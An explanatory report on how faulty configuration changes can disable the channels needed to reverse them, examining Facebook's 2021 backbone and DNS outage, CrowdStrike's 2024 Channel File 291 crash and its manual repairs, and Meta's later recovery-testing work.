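# Faulty changes that disable the channels needed to reverse them

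## How a faulty change is normally reversed

Companies that run large computer services change them many times a day, and some of the changes are faulty. Engineers can often identify and withdraw a faulty change within minutes, but then need hours or days to undo its effects. Recovery tends to take this long when the change has broken something the repair depends on, such as the network the engineers work over, their login system, or the ability of the affected machines to start.

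The security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that had already received the update crashed, and withdrawing it did not by itself restore them. As of July 29, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online, according to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). In October 2021, a single maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centers and cut off the engineers as well, so the company had to send people to the buildings (Facebook, 2021). That outage lasted more than five hours, according to *Facebook*, an article in the trade journal Data Center Frontier.

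### Configuration changes and rollback

A configuration change alters the settings a program reads without changing the program itself, as when someone chooses a new ringtone on a phone. In a large service, these settings include traffic limits, permissions and rules for recognizing an attack. CrowdStrike's update was a configuration change because it supplied data that a program already on the computer used to detect suspicious behavior.

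Such a change usually spreads automatically. An engineer or another program writes the new settings in one central place. Software checks them and sends a copy to each machine, which saves it. The program running there then reads the copy and starts to behave differently. At Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects traffic for many websites, a new setting reaches 90% of the servers within seconds, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). Settings are sent this fast because attackers move quickly too. Both of the faulty changes that disrupted Cloudflare's network in late 2025 were part of its defenses against bots and intruders.

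Engineers configure and manage a system through its control plane, while the data plane is the part that serves users. In a heated house, the thermostat is the control plane and the radiators are the data plane. *Control planes and data planes*, by Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, describes control planes as more complicated than data planes and therefore statistically more likely to fail. This is a problem because engineers normally send repairs through the control plane too.

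A staged rollout slows the spread of a faulty change. The company releases each change to a small share of machines first and widens the release only if they keep working properly. Before the 2025 outages, Cloudflare released software this way, beginning with its own employees' traffic, but it did not stage configuration changes. It has since moved most of its internal configuration changes to gradual release. CrowdStrike began staging its updates after the 2024 crash.

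Operators normally reverse a faulty change by rolling it back, which means returning the system to the version or settings it had before. This requires a last known good state, a stored earlier version or configuration that the operators know worked. Software can also start a rollback automatically under preset conditions, such as a failed test, as AWS recommends in *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback*. Google Cloud says most problems in live systems begin with a change, so it calls rollback the fire extinguisher of the engineers who keep its services running.

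Even so, rollback may end only a minority of serious incidents. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* that rollback resolved 15.2% of high-severity incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services. Engineers repaired the code in only 7.6%, although faulty code had caused 21.5%, because writing and releasing a fix takes longer than rolling back. Some of the other incidents probably involved no change to roll back, such as those caused by worn-out hardware or customers misusing the service. The percentages are a poor guide to the industry because they come from young services at a single company, but the preference for rolling back over fixing the code probably generalizes, since it follows from time pressure.

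### The steps of a reversal

*CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test of how well software can diagnose and repair cloud failures, lists four standard stages of handling an incident: detection, triage (judging how serious the problem is and whose job it is), diagnosis and mitigation. This report uses five steps: detection, diagnosis (including triage), reaching the machines, restoring the old version and restarting the machines. The last three are all part of mitigation, but each can fail separately.

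Noticing the fault depends on monitors, which are programs that measure a service and raise an alarm. Chen and colleagues reproduce a Microsoft monitor that goes off when more than 4% of calls to a service fail over an hour. A lower threshold would catch trouble sooner but raise more false alarms. People have to report what monitors miss, and they reported 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. The alarm then has to reach an engineer's phone or screen, possibly over a network that is part of the fault.

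To find the cause, engineers need logs, a record of recent changes, and a way to talk to each other by chat or telephone. They can easily lose their means of communication. In February 2017, a fault logged millions of people out of Google, whose staff had expected to coordinate the repair over the company's own chat and video services, according to Walcer, Guliani and colleagues in *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* advises engineers to roll back first and diagnose afterward. This works whenever someone can identify the latest change, even if nobody yet understands why it did harm.

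Engineers need a working network, name lookup and login to reach the machines. Name lookup, or DNS, turns a name such as a website's address into the number that computers use to find each other, and internal repair tools rely on it just as browsers do. If the ordinary route is down, engineers use out-of-band access, which reaches equipment without going over the network they are managing, much as a customer with a dead broadband line phones the provider from a mobile. If the login system has failed, they need break-glass access, an emergency way in that bypasses normal login or approval. Cloudflare's version lets certain employees raise their own privileges for urgent repairs.

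When engineers can't reverse the change remotely, someone has to go to the building, and the repair then depends on badges, guards and locks. Facebook's engineers had to do this after losing both the ordinary and the out-of-band network. Once inside, they had to work on hardware that the company had deliberately made hard to modify.

Delivering the old version requires a stored copy, a channel to send it through, and a machine that runs well enough to accept it. The rollback procedure also has to work. *Emergency Response*, a chapter of Google's handbook for engineers, describes a test in which staff blocked access to one database out of a hundred to see what relied on it. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company lost access to key systems. The staff tried to roll back the permissions change and failed, because nobody had rehearsed the procedure in a test environment. A different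 method, which they had tested, restored access within the hour.

When machines all restart at once, the surge in traffic and power use can bring them down again. Power use at individual Facebook data centers had dropped by tens of megawatts during the outage, so the engineers raised the load gradually. A faulty change can also leave a machine unable to start normally. For computers that CrowdStrike's update had crashed, Microsoft's *CrowdStrike issue impacting Windows endpoints* instructs someone at the keyboard to start Windows in safe mode, a reduced form of the system, and possibly to enter a recovery key for the encrypted disk.

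The recovery path is everything needed to reverse a change: monitoring, communication, access, credentials, delivery of the fix and a safe restart. It is most fragile when it contains a circular dependency, where repairing A requires B, but B requires a working A. For example, Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, and the company has said that when an outage takes those products down, "we lose the very pathways we need to fix them."

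AWS tries to avoid the problem by not relying on control planes for recovery. AWS's *Static stability* recommends keeping spare machines running, because launching new ones during an emergency requires the control plane.

### The time to recover

The five steps add up to the time a service needs to recover:

T = detect + diagnose + reach + revert + restart

Another emergency in Google's handbook shows roughly how long the stages of recovery take when the channels needed for it still work. One Friday an engineer pushed a configuration change worldwide to the infrastructure that protects Google's services from abuse. Almost immediately, the machines began to crash, restart and crash again. Alarms went off within seconds. Some engineers, believing that the office network had failed, moved to secure rooms with backup access to the live systems. Within five minutes of the push, the engineer who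 made it had sent out a second change to reverse it, and services began to recover. Detection, diagnosis, access and the revert together took no more than five minutes, while the restart took far longer, up to an hour for some services.

The rollback was quick partly by luck, because the person who made the change was following the company's chat channels, which the release process did not require, and saw complaints about access right after the push. Much of Google's software for troubleshooting and communication ran behind the crashing programs, and the company acknowledges that the outage could have lasted much longer without the quick rollback.

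Suppose the same fault had also cut all remote access to the machines, and someone with the right badge needed three hours (an invented figure) to travel to a data center and get inside. If the other terms stayed the same, T would rise from about one hour to about four. The whole increase would come from "reach", because a trip to the data center would replace a network connection that takes seconds.

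The other terms would also change, because engineers use the same network for monitoring and diagnosis. At Facebook, the loss of name lookup broke many of the tools for investigating outages, and staff could confirm the cause only once they were on site, though that delay was largely spent waiting for access.

### Three failures that look alike

From outside, several quite different failures look the same: the company has found the fault, and the service is still down.

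In one kind of failure, the change cuts the channel that carries commands to the machines. The old settings still exist and the machines would accept them, but operators can't send them, as happened in Facebook's outage. The remedy is either a second channel to the machines or equipment that automatically restores its old settings unless someone confirms the new ones within a set time.

CrowdStrike's channel, by contrast, worked. The company had reverted the file by 05:27 UTC, and any computer that stayed up long enough could download the good version. But CrowdStrike's driver loads early when Windows starts, so a computer could crash before the download. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) told customers to restart each machine so that it could try to download the file, preferably on a wired connection because it would get online sooner, and to repair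 it by hand if it crashed again.

A network command takes roughly as long for ten thousand machines as for ten, but repair by hand takes about N × m / W minutes, where N is the number of machines, m is the minutes each one needs and W is the number of people working. In another invented example, 50 people would need 50 hours to repair 10,000 machines at 15 minutes each.

Sometimes the channel works and the machines respond, but the change can no longer be undone quickly. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives a simple example, in which a new version of a program begins to compress the data it saves. Once it has saved some, the engineers can't go back to the old version, because that version cannot decompress the data. Amazon's engineers call such a step a one-way door, and they avoid it by splitting the change in two. They first release a version that can read both formats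 but still writes the old one, wait a few days, and only then release the version that writes the new format. Each release can then be reversed safely, but after the second they can no longer return to the version that preceded both.

At Google, automation that was retiring one small server site once queued the machines at all such sites worldwide for disk erasure, which could not be quickly undone. Engineers kept their access throughout and diverted users' traffic to larger sites within an hour. Rebuilding most of the lost capacity still took three days, partly because the installation system could not set up thousands of machines at once.

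In other cases there is no recent change to reverse. Microsoft (2026) traced the Microsoft 365 outage of November 12, 2026 to a latent Windows defect exposed by a combination of maintenance and heavy traffic. The defect had been there since July, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026).

A separate emergency network might have shortened Facebook's outage by hours, but it would not have helped with a laptop that crashes at start-up or an erased disk.

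### Rollback as a brake

The traditional safeguard against a bad change is approval, in which someone reviews the change first and can refuse it. Approval is a weak safeguard when it takes seconds. Programs checked both CrowdStrike's update and Facebook's command, and in each case a bug in the checking program let the fault through. Cloudflare's faulty change of November 2025 was an automatic update. Such cases are the basis for the claim that rollback is the real safeguard when approval takes seconds and a change spreads worldwide in minutes. The claim is attractive because rollback doesn't require anyone to foresee the fault, only to notice that something has gone wrong and undo the change.

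If a change reaches nearly every machine within seconds and reversing it takes five minutes, rollback shortens the damage but does not reduce the number of machines affected. Only a staged rollout reduces that number. Rollback also depends on the recovery path still working after the change, and at Facebook and CrowdStrike it did not.

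## Facebook, October 2021: a backbone command that cut off the engineers

Facebook's backbone is a private network of fiber-optic cable, tens of thousands of miles long, that links the company's data centers. The large data centers store the data and do the heavy computing, while smaller facilities connect the backbone to the public internet. When someone opens the app, the request goes to the nearest small facility, which passes it over the backbone to a large one. Engineers often take part of the backbone out of service to repair a fiber, add capacity or update the software on a router, a machine that forwards traffic between lines.

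During one of these jobs, on Monday, October 4, 2021, a command meant to assess available capacity took down every connection in the backbone. Facebook runs such commands through an audit tool, which should have stopped this one but had a bug. The company's account, published the next day, does not give the command or describe the bug. *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that a spokesman, asked about the tool, had nothing to add. The best clue to what the command did is the title of a 2022 talk by Richard, one of the company's managers, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*. Draining a router means moving traffic off it so that engineers can work on it. Maintenance normally drains a few routers at a time, and the command probably drained them all at once.

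Fred Cohen, a security consultant, told Communications of the ACM that no single act should have such consequences, and that a company needs more than one safeguard because all tools have bugs. One such safeguard would have been to drain a few routers at a time and wait to see what happened, which would have limited the damage even with the audit tool broken.

### How the name servers disappeared

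The loss of the backbone caused a second failure. Facebook's smaller facilities also house its name servers, which answer DNS queries for names such as facebook.com. Other networks learn how to reach those servers through the border gateway protocol (BGP), which networks use to announce the addresses they can deliver traffic to. Facebook had set up its name servers to withdraw their BGP announcements whenever they could not reach the data centers. When the backbone went down, all of them lost that connection and withdrew their announcements. The servers were still running, but the rest of the internet could no longer find them.

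Engineers debated this rule for days on the mailing list of NANOG, the North American Network Operators' Group. The rule makes sense under anycast, in which many sites share one numeric address and the internet carries each query to the nearest site. If one site loses its connection and withdraws its announcement, queries go to the next nearest site, and users notice little. In a thread titled *DNS pulling BGP routes?*, Herrin (2021) estimated that when a site stops receiving updates and can't reach any of the others, the trouble is local "99 times out of 100". That estimate is only a rule of thumb, but it explains why a careful engineer would write the rule.

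On October 4, every site failed the same health check and withdrew so that a healthier site could take over, but no healthier site existed. An isolated site could not check the others first, because it had lost the network it would have used. Petach (2021), a network engineer, pointed out in the same thread that spreading the name servers around the world would not have helped. Even if European sites had answered for one name server and North American sites for another, they would all have withdrawn together, because they all relied on the same health check.

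Measurements from outside the company fit this order of events. *Facebook Outage Analysis* (Medina, 2021) reports that tests by the monitoring company ThousandEyes recorded the withdrawals at about 15:39 UTC and failing name lookups at 15:40. Connection errors had appeared around the world just before the lookups failed, as expected if the backbone failed first. One large carrier listed 309 routes to Facebook at noon and 259 at 16:00, and all but one of the missing routes that Medina lists led to name servers. *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* (Martinho and Strickx) reports that Cloudflare staff opened an incident about failed Facebook lookups at 15:51, then realized that something more serious was wrong.

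Ohta (2021), in *Facebook post-mortems*, called the withdrawal rule bad engineering and argued that a company should get its redundancy from several name servers at different addresses. Beecher (2021) answered that the disconnection of the data centers caused the outage. If the name servers had kept answering, they would have directed people to machines that nobody could reach. Beecher is right as far as Facebook's users are concerned, but the rule may have mattered a good deal for the engineers, since some of their repair tools may have run outside the data centers and needed only a working name lookup. Bjørn Mork raised this possibility in an exchange that Slabbert (2021) continued in *Better description of what happened*.

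Moving the names to an outside provider was not a practical fix. Other networks store a copy of the record that lists a domain's name servers, and Facebook's record had a lifetime of two days. Some users' queries would still have gone to the unreachable servers for up to two days after a switch, as Medina explained. But the addresses of Facebook's services had short lifetimes, so stored copies expired soon after the name servers became unreachable, according to APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook's Mistakes*. Amazon avoids the problem by keeping its records with two outside providers at all times.

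### What the engineers lost

The engineers had lost the normal network, the out-of-band access and many of the repair tools that depended on DNS, so they could not send a command to reverse the change or see clearly what they had to reverse.

Employees also lost their usual ways of talking to one another. In a New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel quoted an internal memo about an outage of "all Facebook internal systems and tools", including security systems and the calendar. Workplace, the internal communications platform, failed. Employees had trouble making calls on their work phones and receiving email from outside the company, and some turned to Zoom, LinkedIn and Discord chat rooms. These reports are about employees in general, and Facebook did not explain in its account how the repair team communicated.

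It does not explain why the out-of-band access failed either, which is the detail other companies would most need to avoid the same failure. Engineers could only guess. In a thread from an outages mailing list, preserved in Chapman's *FB Outage AAR I* (2021), George Metz supposed that the staff did not have the numeric addresses of their out-of-band equipment and relied on DNS to supply them. Slabbert suggested that the out-of-band network might have depended on the production network, or that its login check might have needed DNS. Mauch (2021), in *Disaster Recovery Process*, observed that most out-of-band systems now run over the internet, whereas companies once used modems and dial-up lines.

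All of these guesses involve a circular dependency. The emergency route would have shared some part with the network it was meant to restore, and nobody would have noticed while that network was up.

Tom Beecher thought Facebook had probably planned for losing one or more data centers but had judged the loss of all of them too unlikely to plan for. The company's earlier research fits that reading. *Maelstrom*, by Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, describes a Facebook system that moves traffic from failing data centers to healthy ones. Such a system can't help when no healthy data center is reachable.

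### Getting into the buildings

At the data centers, strict entry rules and tamper-resistant hardware slowed the engineers. Staff had to activate special access procedures before anyone could enter and work on the machines. Facebook did not say how long travel, entry and work on the hardware each took.

The reports about badges come from journalists; the company's account does not mention them. During the outage, Krebs on Security (2021) relayed a tweet by Frenkel in which employees said they could not get into Facebook buildings because their badges no longer worked, and suggested that this might be one reason the outage had lasted so long. According to the Times article, some employees who had returned to the office could not enter buildings and conference rooms, and security engineers said they could not get to server areas to assess the outage. The article also cites a memo about a small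 team that went to the data center in Santa Clara, California, to attempt a "manual reset" of the servers.

Kumari (2021), in *Disaster Recovery Process*, doubted that the badges had delayed the repair. He wrote that offices are not data centers and that important buildings have security staff with physical keys or specially controlled cards. This is a fair objection to the stories about office doors, but it does not refute the engineers who said they could not reach the servers. There is fairly good evidence that some badges failed, but no proof that this prolonged the outage. Isaac also withdrew the claim that the team had needed a saw or grinder to get in. His correction, which Bakker (2021) quoted to the NANOG list, said only that physical security had made it hard to enter.

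### Bringing the load back

When the backbone was working again, the data centers were reconnected, but the engineers still could not switch every service on at once. Power use had fallen steeply, and a sudden return of traffic could have endangered anything from the electrical systems to the caches, which store copies of popular data so that the databases don't have to supply it repeatedly.

The engineers had practiced restarting services. In what Facebook calls a "storm" drill, they take a service, a data center or a whole region offline on purpose to see how everything else copes. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) traces the disaster program behind these drills to Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Switching systems back on after the drills had taught the engineers to raise the load gradually, and they brought the services back without another systemwide failure. But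 Facebook had never run a drill that simulated the loss of the whole backbone, so the engineers had not rehearsed how to reach the machines when every remote route was gone.

Sources disagree about when the outage ended, partly because they measure different things, such as the first returning traffic or service for most users. *Facebook suffers global outage* (Madory, 2021), which uses traffic data from the network monitoring company Kentik, reports that traffic began to flow again after about five and a half hours, shortly after 21:00 UTC. Richard put the whole outage at about six hours. Medina at first reported that name lookup was fully restored by 21:30, but said the next day that it began to return at 22:20 and that most users could reach Facebook at 22:45, for a total of seven hours.

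### Security against speed of recovery

Santosh Janardhan, the Facebook vice president who wrote the company's account, acknowledged that measures against intruders had slowed the recovery from the company's own mistake. He thought much better security every day was worth a slower recovery from an event he hoped would be rare.

Rough arithmetic supports him, at least from the company's side. Communications of the ACM cites an estimate that the outage cost Facebook about $60 million, or roughly $10 million an hour over six hours. Suppose that the strict access rules accounted for three of those hours and that such an outage happens once in ten years (both figures are invented). The rules then cost

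3 hours × $10 million ÷ 10 years = $3 million a year

A serious break-in at a company that holds personal data on billions of people could easily cost far more than that, so the rules would pay for themselves even if they prevented one only rarely. But this calculation leaves out everyone else's losses. Samir Munir, who runs a food-delivery service in Delhi, told the Times that his whole business was down because he takes orders over WhatsApp, which Facebook owns. APNIC Labs questioned whether Facebook's customers, advertisers and shareholders were as willing to take risks as the company was.

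Janardhan's argument explains only why the work on site was slow. The engineers had to go there because the out-of-band access had failed, and he did not say whether security had anything to do with that failure.

Petach (2021), in *Facebook post-mortems*, stressed that he knew nothing about the incident itself, but he described how strict security can turn a network fault into a lockout. A company may require every device to present a digital certificate before it can join the office network. Checking those certificates depends on servers elsewhere on the network. If a routing mistake makes the servers unreachable, every laptop fails the check and ends up on a guest network with no access to the out-of-band equipment. The badge readers at the doors are on the same network, so they fail the check too and the doors stay shut.

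Petach's remedy is a separate emergency network that works without certificates, DNS or any other outside system. The company also keeps a binder with the printed addresses of its most important routers and servers, updated a few times a year. Each router has a local account for emergencies only, and the company logs every command entered through it. Petach conceded that an intruder would target this account. His scheme reduces the conflict between security and recovery but doesn't remove it, because the company gets a faster way in but has another entry point to protect.

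Recovery also requires somebody to be in the right building. Dunlap (2021), in *massive facebook outage presently*, remarked during the outage that recovery plans and keys don't do much good if you need a plane to get to the locks. In the thread that Chapman joined, Anthony Hoppe half-jokingly proposed going back to a modem and an ordinary phone line on each router. That would avoid the flight but give attackers another way to get in remotely.

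Other proposals would weaken security only slightly. Maimon (2021) proposed keeping the names of routers, repair tools, door controls and out-of-band equipment on a separate name server, and setting every technician's laptop to use it. An intruder who learns a router's address from such a server still can't log in to the router. Maimon also thought companies should install all new equipment over the out-of-band network, because a network that nobody uses accumulates unnoticed faults and its operators forget how it works.

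Janardhan's argument therefore holds up well for locked buildings and tamper-resistant hardware. It may not apply to the out-of-band failure, because his account does not give the cause. If the emergency route failed because staff needed DNS to find it, the delay brought no security benefit. If a login check blocked them, security caused the delay, and getting in sooner would have required accepting something like Petach's guarded account.

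### Tests of recovery since the outage

Facebook renamed itself Meta later in October 2021. The following May, Meta (2022) described BellJar, a framework for testing whether a system can recover when nearly everything around it has failed. BellJar deals with the same problem as the October outage, but the article does not mention the outage, so it is unclear whether it prompted the work.

A BellJar test starts with a set of virtual machines where all network traffic is blocked and only the basic operating system works. An engineer lists the few outside services the test can rely on, such as DNS or one storage cluster. The test then follows the system's written recovery procedure, using the same commands and tools a person would use in an emergency, and checks whether the system comes up. Teams can run the test on every new version of their software before release, and each successful run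 produces a fresh copy of the procedure.

Starting a test with everything broken exposes dependencies that engineers don't know about, because any such dependency makes the test fail. The more obvious method, switching off one service at a time, can miss them because Meta runs thousands of services and engineers wouldn't know which ones to switch off.

The tests found some odd dependencies. Authorization checks had made emergency tools depend on Meta's web front end. A routine upgrade of the Python programming language had made some recovery tools depend on obscure services. Dependencies on DNS were everywhere, because engineers had come to treat it as part of their own machine and forgotten that it runs over a network. Meta has been changing many of its tools to accept numeric addresses in an emergency. It also built an emergency channel for delivering programs to machines and a toolkit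 for starting services when the software that normally starts them is down.

These tests can miss one kind of circular dependency. Suppose A needs B, B needs C, and C needs A. Each system is tested on the assumption that the one it needs is healthy, so all three tests pass, but none of the systems could start after a total failure. To find these loops, Meta combines all the teams' lists of assumptions into one graph and searches it.

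A loop still got through in Twine, the system Meta uses to start and stop its programs. Twine's scheduler relies on a small coordination service, and the company had mistakenly put one copy of that service under the same scheduler's control. A faulty update then caused the scheduler to shut down programs, including the coordination service, which brought down the scheduler itself. Lopreiato and colleagues recount that engineers could not revert the update in the normal way because that required a working scheduler. The engineers used the BellJar toolkit to start a copy of the scheduler by hand, with the faulty code disabled. Once this copy had restarted the affected programs, they rolled back the update in the normal way.

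Most users noticed only a short outage. Meta had staged the rollout, so the fault reached a single data center, and the engineers could send users' traffic elsewhere while they worked. A talk summary from the engineering conference series @Scale dates what appears to be the same incident to March 2025 and reports that Meta contained it within minutes. The incident is good evidence that the toolkit and staged rollout work, but the engineers had an easier task than in 2021 because the fault had not disabled the network. Lopreiato and colleagues add that engineers rarely use such tools because major outages are uncommon, and that their team now holds regular, mandatory drills.

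The storm drills have also become harsher. Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes a version in which staff cut the power to an entire region at once, without taking protective steps first. They then wait about as long as a real response would take before isolating the region from the rest of the company's systems. Meta worked up to this in stages, starting with regions not yet in service, then its newest and smallest live regions, and finally large regions with critical storage and AI workloads.

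Preparing for these drills exposed a fault much like the one in the name servers. The signal that Twine sends to shut services down in an orderly way during a power failure also shut down parts of Twine itself, which left other services running with nothing to stop them. Meta now lets the control plane ignore power-related shutdown signals. It also keeps a recovery kit that can start Twine without relying on Twine itself, in case the tests missed a circular dependency.

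After the 2021 outage, Janardhan wrote that Facebook would look for ways to simulate losing the backbone. The power drills Meta described in 2026 each switch off one region and leave the others running and connected.

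## CrowdStrike, July 2024: a withdrawn update that crashed machines could not receive

In July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty file and had a good one ready for download 78 minutes later. Its network still worked, unlike Facebook's in 2021, so it could still send out a repair. But many customers' computers crashed before they could download the good file, and they stayed down until someone fixed them in person.

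### What Falcon does inside Windows

CrowdStrike sells a security program called the Falcon sensor, which companies install on their laptops and servers. The sensor compares the behavior of other programs with known signs of an attack and can block a program that matches.

Part of CrowdStrike's software runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, which can access all of the computer's memory. Most programs run in user mode, where each can access only its own memory. If a user-mode program tries to read from an invalid address, Windows closes that program and everything else keeps running. The same mistake in the kernel stops the whole computer and brings up a blue error screen.

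Security companies take this risk because the kernel lets their software see so much. CrowdStrike explained in its root cause analysis that, from the kernel, its sensor can follow every new process and every file that a program writes or deletes, and can stop malware before it does harm. Some malware starts before ordinary programs do, so the sensor's driver, the part in the kernel, loads early when Windows starts, which made recovery harder.

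CrowdStrike updates its sensor with new software versions and new detection rules. It releases new versions to its own staff first, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. In 2024 it released the rules, which it calls Rapid Response Content, without these precautions because they are meant to catch new methods of attack quickly. Customers who ran an older version of the software still got the newest rules.

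Microsoft's driver certification offered little protection either. CrowdStrike submits each sensor version for testing with the rules current at the time, so rules written later don't go through those tests.

### The missing twenty-first value

The rules reach the sensor in channel files. Channel File 291 holds rules about named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other and which attackers can abuse. CrowdStrike introduced this kind of rule in sensor version 7.11, released on February 28, 2024. Each rule has 21 fields, and the sensor is supposed to compare each field with one input. But the code that collects the inputs supplied only 20.

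Nobody noticed for almost five months, because every rule had a wildcard in its 21st and last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor did not need to look up the 21st input. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard there, and so did the rules it released in March and April. On July 19 the company released two more rules, one of which had a real condition in the 21st field. The program that checks new rules let it through because that program was also written for 21 inputs.

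The crash began when a program on the computer created a named pipe and Windows notified the sensor's driver. The driver built a list of 20 memory addresses, one for each input. The new rule required a 21st, so the driver took whatever number followed the list in memory, treated it as an address and tried to read from it. The address was invalid, so Windows stopped the computer. CrowdStrike had designed this part of the sensor to cope with faulty rules, but error-handling code in a driver can't catch this kind of bad read.

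Checking the length of the list before reading from it would have prevented the crash. CrowdStrike added that check to the code on July 25.

### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the computers

The update went out at 04:09 UTC, just after midnight in New York and early Friday afternoon in Sydney. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, and computers that had been off or disconnected until then were unaffected. A day later, Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft did not explain how it made this estimate. It attributed the wide disruption to CrowdStrike's use by many businesses that run critical services.

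Withdrawing the update changed only what computers downloaded afterward. The bad file was already on customers' disks. Each time a crashed computer restarted, the driver loaded, read the file and crashed the computer again when it next evaluated a named pipe.

Customers also had to work out which of their computers needed help, and a crashed computer can't report its condition. CrowdStrike gave them a search for computers that had received a file during the 78 minutes and had since been offline for more than an hour. The results would also include a laptop whose owner had shut it down.

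About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online at midnight UTC at the end of July 29. That was nearly eleven days after the release, about 200 times as long as the company took to withdraw the file. The 99% covers all Windows sensors, including those on computers that never crashed. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) puts normal weekly variation at about 1%, so recovery may have been complete by then. But 1% of at least 8.5 million sensors is at least 85,000, so many computers may still have been down. On August 6 the company was still addressing customers who had not recovered.

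### Restarting until the download wins

A computer could escape the cycle by finishing a single download of the good file before the next crash. According to CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), the sensor uses a copy of the file timestamped 05:27 UTC or later whenever it has one, even if the bad copy is still in the same folder.

Plugging in a network cable made a restart more likely to fix a crashed machine. On the afternoon of July 19, CrowdStrike mentioned cables only as a help with manual repairs, but by early the next morning it was strongly recommending that customers plug one in before trying a restart.

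A small difference in the odds matters a good deal over many restarts. Suppose that a computer on Wi-Fi has one chance in ten of finishing the download in time, and that a cable raises this to one in five (both figures are invented). If each restart is an independent try, the chances of at least one success in ten restarts are

Wi-Fi: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Cable: 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Real restarts were probably not independent. If a computer always created a named pipe before its network connection came up, it would crash before it could download the fix, however many times its owner restarted it. CrowdStrike did not say in its root cause analysis how many computers recovered by restarting.

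### Repair by hand

For the other computers, CrowdStrike published manual instructions at 06:30 UTC, an hour after its first alert. They consisted of four steps:

1. Start the computer in safe mode, which loads only the most necessary drivers, or in the Windows recovery environment, a small separate system for repairs.
2. Open the folder in which CrowdStrike keeps its files. In the recovery environment, this means switching to the right disk first, because the command line opens on a different one.
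3. Delete the file whose name begins with C-00000291, and nothing else.
4. Shut the computer down completely and start it again.

A technician can do this in a few minutes, and a careful employee can do it with instructions over the phone. But someone has to be at the keyboard, because remote management software normally needs Windows to be running.

Better tools came over the next few days. CrowdStrike's *Using the Microsoft Recovery Tool for Automated Host Remediation* (2024) describes a program, released by July 21, that puts the repair on a USB stick. A technician starts the computer from the stick, and the program finds and deletes the file. This saves typing and prevents mistakes, but still requires a visit to each machine. Starting from the stick also takes some care, because the key that opens the necessary menu varies by computer model.

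On July 22, CrowdStrike (2024) explained how to build similar repair disks and noted that companies could also boot computers from them over the network. This can save technicians from carrying a USB stick from machine to machine, but only if the company had already set up network booting. CrowdStrike gave no general instructions for network booting because company networks differ too much.

### Encrypted disks and missing keys

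Many companies encrypt their laptops with BitLocker, a Windows feature that prevents a thief from reading the disk. When the computer starts normally, a security chip unlocks the disk without the user noticing. If it starts in some other way, such as from a USB stick, BitLocker can require a 48-digit recovery key, because a thief might start it that way to read the disk. This protection also obstructs technicians who start a laptop from a USB stick to repair it.

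Companies usually store these keys centrally. CrowdStrike linked to instructions for nine systems that hold or manage them, including Microsoft's Azure cloud and Active Directory, the directory where many companies keep records of their users and computers. One of the nine, Workspace ONE, can let employees look up their own keys on a web page. This helps when thousands of people need a key on the same morning, if they have a phone or another working computer.

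Central storage can also create a circular dependency. Active Directory runs on Windows servers, and a company may well protect those servers with Falcon. If they crash too, the company must repair a server before it can get the keys it needs to repair its laptops. If the server's disk is also encrypted and its key exists only in the directory, the company is locked out of both the server and the laptops. It then needs a copy of the server's key stored elsewhere, such as on paper in a safe, or a backup of the directory that it can restore on another machine.

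CrowdStrike's root cause analysis does not say whether any customers were caught in this loop. Some customers evidently could not get their keys, since the company published an experimental workaround the day after the crash. In CrowdStrike's *BitLocker recovery without recovery keys* (2024), the user skips both requests for the key, opens a command line in the recovery environment and sets Windows to use safe mode at the next start. The user then logs in, deletes the file and switches safe mode off again. The workaround doesn't break the encryption. It probably works because the start-up settings are outside the encrypted part of the disk and the computer then starts from its own disk in nearly the usual way, so the security chip unlocks it.

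The workaround required the user to log in with a local administrator's password, which most employees didn't have. It didn't help companies that kept those passwords in the same directory as the recovery keys. Some computers also needed their disk settings changed first, and CrowdStrike warned that the steps would not work on every configuration.

### Servers in the cloud

Virtual servers in a cloud were easier to repair because administrators could fix them remotely. A virtual server is a simulated computer, and its disk is a block of data in the provider's storage that any other virtual server can open. An administrator could detach the disk from a crashed server, back it up, attach it to a healthy server, delete the bad file and reattach the disk to the original server.

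Administrators could also restore a server from a snapshot, a saved copy of its disk, taken before 04:09 UTC. This is an ordinary rollback, and it discards whatever the server has saved since the snapshot.

Both methods worked because the cloud's control plane does not depend on the crashed server. The administrator sends commands to the provider's systems, which can move a disk even if Windows on it will not start. The administrator can also script those commands, so one person can repair hundreds of servers. By July 20, CrowdStrike was linking to an automated repair procedure for Google's cloud, and Microsoft reported that CrowdStrike had helped it develop a way to speed up repairs in Azure. An office laptop has no external control plane, so someone had to repair it from the keyboard.

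### The cost in labor

If every affected computer had needed 15 minutes of somebody's time (an invented figure), the total would have been

8.5 million × 15 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 2.1 million hours

Working 2.1 million hours would take about 27,000 people ten days at eight hours a day. Fewer machines than this assumes needed repair by hand, because many computers recovered after a restart and scripts repaired many of the cloud servers, so the figure is a rough upper bound. The true total could be higher, because the estimate of 15 minutes per machine leaves out travel, hunting for recovery keys and waiting on the phone, and some machines surely took longer.

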